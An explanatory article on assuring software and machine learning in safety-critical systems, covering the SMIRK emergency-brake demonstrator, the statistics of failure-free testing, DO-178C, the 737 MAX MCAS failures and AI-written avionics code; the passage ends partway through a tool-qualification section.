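# Safety Checks Before Deploying Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems

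## What safety engineers check before software is used

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the flight controls of an airliner, the brakes of a car or the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. The industries that build these systems check the software in them before anyone relies on it, under rules developed over decades. These systems are now beginning to use machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from data instead of a programmer's instructions. Most of the rules were written before this change.

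The idea behind the rules is the carpenter's proverb "measure twice, cut once". The advice is good for carpenters because of some facts about carpentry that nobody bothers to spell out. For software, checking first makes sense under four conditions:

1. The developers can state the required behaviour in advance. A carpenter knows how long the shelf should be.
2. Tests are good evidence about later use. A board that measures 80 centimetres on the bench will measure 80 centimetres on the wall.
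3. The version that passed the tests is the version that runs. Nobody swaps the board between measuring and cutting.
4. A mistake costs more than the delay. Measuring again takes seconds, and a board cut short is waste.

The last condition can fail even when lives are at stake, though people tend to take it for granted in those cases. If a new brake would prevent deaths, delaying it for another month of checking also results in deaths.

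### The usual sequence, followed through an automatic brake

Safety engineers work in much the same order across industries, though the details differ. The order below roughly follows *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering.

One small example is SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They built it to brake for pedestrians on rural roads and published its safety documents along with the software. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Radar detects objects ahead, a neural network uses the camera image to classify each object as a pedestrian or not, and the software applies full braking if a collision is close.

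Safety engineers start with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. The SMIRK team identified two hazards in a workshop. The system might fail to brake when a person is in the way, which the team called a missed pedestrian, or it might brake when it should not, for a traffic cone or an animal, which they called ghost braking.

Engineers then rate how bad each hazard is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises the method for cars. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazard's severity, exposure (how often the circumstances come up) and controllability (whether the driver can still prevent the harm). Together, these ratings determine the assurance level, which sets how much checking the software must pass.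 The levels for cars run from A to D, with D the strictest, while those for aviation run from A, the strictest, to E, which requires no checking.

Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can also brake. They rated ghost braking, where the car brakes for something that isn't there, as a little less severe but almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. A system that brakes too readily is therefore not the cautious choice, even if it protects the people in front of the car.

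The developers derive safety requirements from the hazards, and these should be specific enough that a test can reveal a violation. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which rules out both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. More detailed requirements set numerical limits. For objects less than four seconds from collision, the network must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres, and keep false detections to 0.1% per image. The camera supplies ten images a second, so a single miss may do no harm. Another requirement therefore limits repeated misses. In 99% of sequences of five images, the network must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

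During design, engineers choose parts and safeguards that will meet the requirements. SMIRK's main safeguard is a detector that rejects camera input unlike anything in the training data, so that the car does not brake for an object the network was not trained to classify.

Verification and validation come next, and newcomers often confuse them. Verification means checking that the system meets its written requirements. For SMIRK, the team ran the network on images not used in its training, then tested the complete braking system in simulated encounters. Validation means checking that the requirements themselves describe a safe system. The four-second threshold came from an earlier design, and the team validated it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. The 93% figure came from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring learned components, and the team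 checked it empirically. A borrowed number is a reasonable starting point for a demonstrator, but a car on sale would need a stronger justification for it, because software can pass every verification test against a requirement that is too weak.

People who did not build the system should do this checking. The National Academies recommend a separate verification and validation team. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, since agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are sound. The SMIRK project used formal inspections, in which reviewers read the requirements individually over two weeks, compared findings in a meeting and later confirmed the corrections. The reviewers all worked in automotive research and development. Their review was thorough, but it was not fully independent because they came from the organisations that ran the project.

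The results go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A British military aviation rule, *RA1205 Issue 8*, requires a "coherent and convincing Safety argument backed up by valid supporting evidence". The stated use matters as much as the argument. SMIRK's safety case applies to a deliberately tiny operating domain (the conditions in which a system is designed to work), but the case for its one learned component still relies on 34 items of evidence.

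Once the system is in service, its operator keeps monitoring it, and the quality of that monitoring depends on how failures are recorded. If a log records only "failure", without separating a missed pedestrian from ghost braking, an assessor can't be sure what went wrong. Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious reading of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also point out that when any automatic system brakes and nobody gets hurt, this does not show that it needed to brake. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, using a model that may itself be wrong.

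### How a learned model differs from written code

SMIRK contains software of both kinds. Ordinary code calculates the time to collision from distance and closing speed, then compares the result with four seconds. A reviewer can read this code and follow a documented link, which engineers call traceability, from the requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that check them.

Developers cannot write an explicit rule for recognising a pedestrian, so they collect images, mark the pedestrians in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output matches the marks. The resulting behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The training data therefore serve as part of the specification. The National Academies go further and describe the set of training examples as the learned component's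 specification, in place of the written functional specification that a conventional component has.

That specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of camera image and radar reading. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this assumption. Data can also specify the wrong thing. One system meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of bears. It would score well on any test set in which the bears stood in snow, so the National Academies want testers to alter backgrounds and other irrelevant features.

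Training also tends to lower the average error by doing well on common cases and worse on rare ones, which in safety work are often the deadly ones. To address this, the National Academies favour dividing the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and setting an accuracy target for each according to the harm at stake. Developers would then collect data until the model met every target. This restores something like a written requirement, but it takes much more data work, and the list of scenarios may still be incomplete.

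Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use, weakens the second condition, that tests are good evidence. The training data can miss part of the operating domain or come from a simulator that looks different from the real world. Cases that were rare in the training data can also become common in use, as when a hospital that treats mostly military veterans adopts an imaging model trained at a university hospital. The simulator problem affects all of SMIRK. Borg and colleagues found that synthetic data are especially weak as negative examples because a simulator contains only the non-pedestrians that someone has added to it.

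An obvious defence is a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, as SMIRK's is meant to do. The National Academies consider such detectors necessary but never perfect. A neural network learns only the features that its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in features the network never needed, the network represents them alike, and the detector cannot tell them apart. The detector's error rate is also hard to measure. Testers can hold back some unusual objects and count how many it catches, but the result applies to real use only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter, which nobody can check before deployment. Unfamiliar test examples are also hard to keep, because once developers have examples of a new kind of object, they usually want to train the network on them, which makes that kind familiar.

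For an open world, where unfamiliar things keep turning up, the National Academies therefore call for an outer loop of detecting novelties, collecting data on them, and retraining. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the third condition because each retraining produces an untested version. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, observe that traditional safety engineering assumes the first unit deployed is already safe enough and, apart from recalls, will need no later changes. They doubt that practicable validation can support that assumption for systems based on machine learning.

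A mathematical proof can cover inputs that no tester tried, but proofs about neural networks cover very little so far. The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use. The properties these methods can prove mostly concern small changes to an image's pixels, of the kind an attacker might make. A change in the weather is much harder to express as a formula. The report's overall finding is that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Engineers rely on testing to verify most of them, which raises the question of how much testing would be enough.

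### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

Suppose a piece of software fails at a constant average rate of p failures per hour. Failures can be random even if the software is not, because the situations that trigger its faults, which are present from the start, arrive unpredictably. The chance of running for one hour without a failure is about 1 − p, and the chance of running for n hours without one is about (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn).

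Testers who want 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p per hour need a test that software with a rate of p or worse would pass at most 5% of the time. Software with a failure rate of p has a probability of e^(−pn) of running for n hours without a failure. Setting this to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3.0, so n is about 3/p. To show that software fails less than once every 1/p hours on average, testers must therefore run it for about three times that long without a failure.

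| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | On one copy | On 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The same rule applies when tests are counted in separate demands instead of hours. About 43 independent encounters without a miss would support the claim that a brake misses fewer than 7% of pedestrians, and a simulator could run those in an afternoon. Supporting a claim of one miss in a million would take three million encounters. Every encounter has to resemble real use, and after a single failure the count starts again, because the developers repair the fault and the repaired program is a new one that has not been tested.

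The last row of the table is a real target. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) traces it to the US and European aviation authorities, which require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire life of an aircraft type. Engineers interpret this as at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

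In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten times stricter than one in a billion hours, and calculated how long a tester would wait on average to see a single failure. The wait is 1,141,550 years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Among real-time programs, only those that act very rarely can be tested to this standard in a practical time. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.32 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so their testing can't be shortened this way.

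Butler and Finelli then examined the proposed shortcuts. One was to record how the failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate the curve. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to under 0.001 over six bugs. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

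Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. This estimate depends on independence, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. They found far more coinciding errors than independence would allow, apparently because people make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Better-made versions might fail independently, but no experiment of practical length could show whether they do. Butler and Finelli calculated that if coinciding errors occurred once in ten million hours, a tester could run the versions for a century and probably never see one. They called this a "terrible bind" in which one must either accept a much lower reliability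 requirement or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined testing, bug-removal curves, redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that each becomes insufficient as the dependability requirement gets stricter. Combining them helps, but for some real applications the combination still fell short by several orders of magnitude. The remaining options were to deploy such systems with limited confidence, keep them out of use, or openly set a weaker requirement and treat that choice as a political decision about acceptable risk.

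Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They acknowledged that much faster computers had made enormous simulated tests practical, but the doubt had moved to whether the simulator, and the program that judges its results, can be trusted. This concern is quite relevant to machine learning, where simulators supply both tests and training data. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading by explaining that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what can be demonstrated, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

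Regulators differ on whether software needs statistical testing. Western civil aviation authorities accept proof of good development practice under the standard DO-178C and do not ask for a statistical demonstration of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini find this unsatisfying because good practice raises the chance that software has no faults but does not imply any particular failure rate. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and, separately, for confidence-building measures that include statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues explain that it can do so largely because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so no single layer has to meet the extreme target alone. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at the top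 safety level, while another part recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor usually has some evidence about the software before testing it, such as the care taken by the development team or a similar product's years of safe service. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine this evidence with test results. The assessor states a degree of belief before the test and updates it afterwards. However, it is hard to express evidence such as "a careful team" as a probability. Bishop and colleagues use a conservative version of the method, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them.

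In the driverless-car example from Bishop and colleagues, prior evidence reduces the fatality-free driving required from 275 million miles to 69 million, but only if the assessor is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. For ordinary software, mature verification methods could provide some of that confidence. Bishop and colleagues point out that machine learning undermines those methods, so systems that use it have weaker prior evidence even though they need it more.

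Experience in one operating domain also applies only partly to another. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 failure-free scenarios in a new domain. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old domain raises the assessor's confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. This limit depends on the assessor's initial assumptions, including how similar the two domains are.

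A stated failure rate can also mislead if it leaves out the chance that the safety argument behind it is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives a formula that includes this chance. If an assessor has confidence P that the probability of an accident per use is at most q, and believes it is at most Q otherwise, then the risk on the next use is at most Pq + (1 − P)Q. For example, if the assessor is 99% confident that the probability is at most one in a billion, and believes it is at most one in a thousand otherwise, the bound is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt, so proving an even smaller q would barely lower the bound.

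Accident-free use lowers the bound on the accident rate only slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident in a limit of one accident per 100,000 uses needs about 1,000 accident-free uses before believing even a limit of one per 10,000. This supports staged release, in which a few units run first and each stage must go well before the next begins.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, also recommends a backup claim, a weaker one that would still hold if the main argument failed. If the assessor in the one-in-a-billion example could show that the risk would then be one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand, the bound on early risk would fall a hundredfold, to about one in ten million. A run-time monitor, a simpler component that watches the learned one and takes over when it crosses a limit, is a natural candidate for such a backup, but it needs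 its own evidence. Bishop and colleagues caution in their work on driverless cars that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular vehicle it monitors.

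## Airliner software rules and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airline cannot put a new type of airliner into service until an aviation authority has certified its design, including the software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in Europe. Both accept compliance with the standard DO-178C as evidence that software is fit to fly. DO-178C was published in December 2011 as a revision of DO-178B, which dates from 1992. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reports that the industry thought the older version already struck the right balance between effort and confidence, so the committee set out to modernise it "without raising the bar".

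DO-178C is not a law, and EASA's guidance *AMC 20-115D* (2017) allows a company to propose another method if it can show an equivalent level of safety. A company that chooses DO-178C must meet every objective for its software's assurance level and keep the evidence ready for inspection.

### From severity to assurance level

The level depends on what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. Engineers determine it through a safety assessment of the whole system before they apply DO-178C, as Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains.

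| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 71 | Every condition, by a measure called MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
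| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is a specific thing to demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Levels A, B and C have nearly the same number of objectives, but level A requires an independent check for many more of them than level C. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, counts 33 objectives that need an independent check at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C. A check is independent if someone other than the item's author does it, even if that person works for the same company.

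### Traceability and test coverage on a real rule

An airliner's spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wings after landing. They destroy the wings' lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can grip. Raising them in flight could be disastrous, so the software needs a rule for deciding whether the aircraft has landed. On early Airbus A320s, the rule was roughly that the spoilers would deploy if the pilots had armed them and either both main landing gear legs were compressed or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots.

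The DO-178C process does not suit a neural network. Engineers following it would start from a requirement on the whole system, such as "the spoilers deploy only on the ground". From that they would derive a high-level requirement for the software, then low-level requirements precise enough to program from (the 72 knots would appear here), and then the code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how, at level A, they must document the links through all four layers in both directions. A reviewer can then trace forwards to check that the programmers left no requirement out, and backwards to check why any line of code is there. Code with no requirement behind it counts as a defect in the application even if it works perfectly.

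Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. A gap can mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not exist. At level A, engineers measure modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must make each condition in a decision both true and false, and show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed.

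The spoiler rule has three conditions, so there are eight possible combinations. Four are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Armed | Both legs compressed | Wheels above 72 knots | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, and the result changes. The result also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the landing gear, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in the wheel speed. At level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough because they produce both outcomes of the decision. However, they would pass even if the programmer had written the wheel-speed comparison backwards, so that the spoilers deployed below 72 knots. Test 3 exposes that mistake. For a decision with n independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1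 tests, so ten conditions need about 11 tests, while testing every combination would need 1,024.

The standard also covers what happens after testing. If a company modifies approved software, EASA expects it to analyse the effects of the change and repeat verification where the analysis shows it is needed. Software that mechanics load onto an aircraft must have a part number that can be checked after installation, and safeguards must prevent loading at critical moments such as cruise. Aviation uses these rules to make sure that the version that passed the tests is the one that flies. Programs that automate the checks may need their own qualification.

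### What the one-in-a-billion figure applies to

The rules don't require level A software to fail less than once in a billion flight hours, though people often say they do. The mistake is understandable. Rapita Systems, for instance, prints a failure rate beside each software level, with one in a billion next to level A.

The figure of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single catastrophic failure condition of the aircraft system, such as losing all control of pitch. The European guidance on system safety, AMC 25.1309, explains where it came from. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of aircraft systems, which gives one per ten million hours for all systems together. Regulators assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions,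 which leaves one per billion hours for each.

For hardware, engineers can add and multiply measured failure rates to see whether a design meets the target. If either of two independent parts can do the job and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. DO-178C assigns software no failure rate, and warns that engineers cannot use its levels as if they were rates. A level A program has met 71 objectives, but that doesn't establish how often it will fail. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish this either when the target failure rate is so low. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, take aviation as proof that quantitative safety thresholds are possible for very complex systems. That is fair for the system as a whole, but not for the software inside it.

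### Has certified software ever caused a crash?

Levy and Perl also repeat a popular industry claim that nobody on record has attributed an airliner crash to a failure of DO-178-certified software. This seems to be true if "failure" means that the program departed from its requirements. But that definition excludes crashes to which software contributed while meeting its requirements, which makes the claim much less reassuring.

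In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew expected a crosswind and came in fast and slightly banked, so one landing gear leg touched the runway about nine seconds before the other. The wheels on the ground slid on the water instead of spinning up. The spoiler software therefore had neither of the signs it used to detect a landing, and it kept the spoilers down. Its requirements specified this behavior, so it would have passed all four tests in the table above. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions and the weather, but the delay in braking contributed.

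Two other cases fall outside the claim for different reasons. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than a hundred people, but it did not crash and nobody died. Australian investigators traced the incident to a faulty unit that sent out false spikes in sensor data, and to a weakness in how the flight-control computers filtered them. In May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on a test flight, killing four people, after a mistake during installation erased data that the engine-control software needed.

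Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 program versions, has long argued that software-related accidents nearly always come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The clean record is decent evidence that DO-178C produces programs that match their specifications, but not that the specifications are safe. The 737 MAX is the clearest case of software meeting an unsafe specification.

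### MCAS

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Each crash began when one sensor gave a false reading and a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by pushing the nose down.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings produced extra lift, and the control column became lighter to pull than the rules allow. MCAS compensated by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It activated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and Boeing expected that pilots would never notice it.

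The original version of MCAS acted only if the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, as in a hard turn at speed, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, near a stall. The tail has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, which a slow aircraft would not meet. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single bad reading could now trigger MCAS and move the stabiliser about four times as far as the original version could.

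In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard analysis. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, and kept that rating after increasing the function's authority. Aviation rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

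Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. It checked this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as it would under MCAS. The Safety Board pointed out that the test did not include the false sensor reading that would cause such a movement. On a real flight, that reading would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and trigger alerts about airspeed and altitude. Unlike the test pilots, the Lion Air crew had to diagnose several problems at once.

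Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transportation committee, found that Boeing never reported this result to the FAA.

Boeing also treated repeated activations as no worse than one, because it expected pilots to restore the balance fully each time. If a pilot corrected the stabiliser and the sensor still read high, MCAS waited five seconds and started again. On the Lion Air flight the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the crew lost control. The day before, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault in the same aircraft and survived by switching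 off the motor that drives the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, since Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand.

### Who was checking

The FAA lets approved employees of a manufacturer make many certification findings on its behalf. It has done some version of this for decades, because it has too few engineers to examine every part of every aircraft and because the manufacturer's staff often know the design best. The weakness is that these employees are paid by the company that needs the approval.

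The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of ten aviation authorities and NASA, reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Information about MCAS was scattered, and Boeing did not update some of the documents promptly when the design changed. The inspector general of the US transportation department found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase in MCAS's authority, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

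Boeing had a financial interest in limiting pilot training. The House committee found that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA, which believed the function would almost never operate, agreed.

In both crashes MCAS did what its requirements specified, so verification could not have caught the problem, however strict it was. The mistake was in validation, because the requirements described a system that was safe only if sensors rarely failed and pilots reacted quickly amid many alarms. Only two of the four conditions for checking before deployment held. The tested version was the version that flew, and the harm from the mistake far exceeded the harm from a delay. The other two conditions failed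 because Boeing had specified the wrong behaviour in advance and its simulator tests were poor evidence about a real emergency.

### The repair and the law

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It sent a reminder of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed. The FAA then grounded the MAX until November 2020.

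The repaired MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each genuine rise in the angle of attack, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Pilots must now practise the failure in a simulator.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the controls without a pilot's input. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. Before it delegates findings on critical design features, it must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. This review should help if the FAA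 has staff who can recognise when an assumption suits the manufacturer but is unrealistic.

### The MAX 10 in late 2026

The FAA certified the largest version, the 737 MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, it is the first commercial aircraft approved under the full requirements of the 2020 act. It has an improved angle-of-attack system. Its approval means that newly certificated 737s must have similar protections from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

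A fault in the flight management software, which plans and guides the route, nearly delayed the approval of the 737 MAX 10. If pilots abandon a landing and climb away, the software's automatic vertical guidance can become unavailable during part of the procedure that follows. The Canadian airline WestJet found the fault in November 2024, but Boeing did not inform other customers for nearly two years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*. The FAA stopped the certification on 28 September 2026, and Boeing's shares fell 6.9% that day, according to The Straits Times' *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue* (2026).

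An FAA review board cleared the software within the week. In *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, Ryan (2026) quotes the agency's reason, that "the pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and receive clear indications. The FAA issued a non-mandatory bulletin, and Boeing supplied interim procedures while it worked on a permanent fix. The FAA therefore certified the MAX 10 with a known software fault.

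The FAA's decision is more defensible than it sounds, because the fault takes away a convenience, whereas MCAS kept moving the controls against the pilots, who in the Lion Air case had never heard of it. WestJet said that it had seen no problems in service and that its training covered the situation. Still, the decision relies on an assumption about how crews will behave when their workload suddenly rises close to the ground, and that kind of assumption has failed before. The two-year silence is also hard to reconcile with the lesson of the MAX, even if the fault is minor.

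Several airlines were stricter than the regulator. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US carriers had avoided the new software for years because of this and other glitches, and stayed with a version almost a decade old. United Airlines refused to accept aircraft with the new software. Older MAX models can run either version, and Boeing went back to the earlier one to keep delivering them, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing*. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 can run only the new version.

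### Why the industry accepts the delay

Certifying the MAX 10 took 976 test flights and more than 2,060 flight hours. The smaller MAX 7 got its certificate in August 2026 after more than eight years. Companies in most industries would find such a long process intolerable, and some people in aviation do too. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked in September whether certification could move faster. He argued that private investors will not pay for new ideas that take a decade to approve, and that China will overtake the United States as a result. In June the FAA had proposed writing commonly granted exemptions and special conditions into its regulations, so that companies would not have to negotiate them each time. This could save time without weakening any check if the exemptions were sound to begin with.

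In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report for the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt studied whether competition was making aviation careless about AI. He interviewed experts from across the industry and found little sign of the "race to the bottom" that many people feared, in which companies cut safety work to beat their rivals. If anything, he found a long, slow race to the top, partly because of extensive regulation. Hardly anyone was offering neural networks for critical functions at the time, so the interviews are better evidence of aviation's habits than of how the industry would respond to a strong commercial temptation.

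With the MAX, Boeing gave in to the temptation to avoid delay. The House committee describes heavy pressure to catch up with Airbus's competing A320neo. The consequences show why manufacturers usually accept the delay. Regulators around the world grounded every MAX, including the hundreds that had never had a problem, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. A crash is public, investigators usually establish the cause, and the manufacturer cannot sell the aircraft until the regulator is satisfied. Airlines are also expert buyers. United could read a fault report and turn down an aircraft, and because it had ordered 167 of the MAX 10, Boeing had to take its concerns seriously.

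Companies that make general-purpose AI face weaker versions of these pressures. They can be sued and lose customers' trust, but most harms are harder to see than a crash and harder to trace to one product. Few of their customers can examine a model as an airline examines an aircraft. In most countries, no authority has to approve a model before it goes on sale. Levy and Perl note that the United States had no binding federal AI law as of early 2026, and that no major framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Developers can also change a model after release at little cost, which tempts them to release first and fix problems later.

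The incentives depend more on the market than on the technology. An AI company that wants to sell software for an airliner's flight controls has to wait for certification, just as any other supplier does.

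## AI-written code in safety-critical software

Engineers can use AI to write the software for an aircraft or a car without putting any AI in the vehicle. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, produces ordinary source code that reviewers can read, trace to requirements and test as they would a human programmer's. A 2026 article in Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, distinguishes generating code this way from running learned models on board. Learned models don't fit the kind of evidence that the rules require, while generated code mainly adds to how much people have to check.

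Most of the conditions for checking software before deployment therefore still hold. Engineers can state the required behaviour in advance, and the approved code stays the same even if the vendor replaces the model that wrote it. A mistake in flight software is as harmful as ever. It is doubtful, though, that tests are good evidence of how the code will behave in later use, because the model that wrote the code may also have written the tests.

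### When a tool needs qualification

Aviation already has a standard, DO-330, for programs that write or check other programs. It is a companion to DO-178C. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for its job on a particular aircraft system. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a company must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output.

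A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, could easily introduce an error. Aerospace projects typically don't qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program anyway. But if a tool turns engineers' diagrams into level A source code, and nobody compares the code with the diagrams, the company must qualify that tool to the strictest level.

Tool qualification has five levels, with level 1 the strictest. A tool's level depends on what the tool could get wrong and on the assurance level of the software.

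| Use of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks the software, and the company drops other checks because of the result | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Checks the software, and replaces only that one check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

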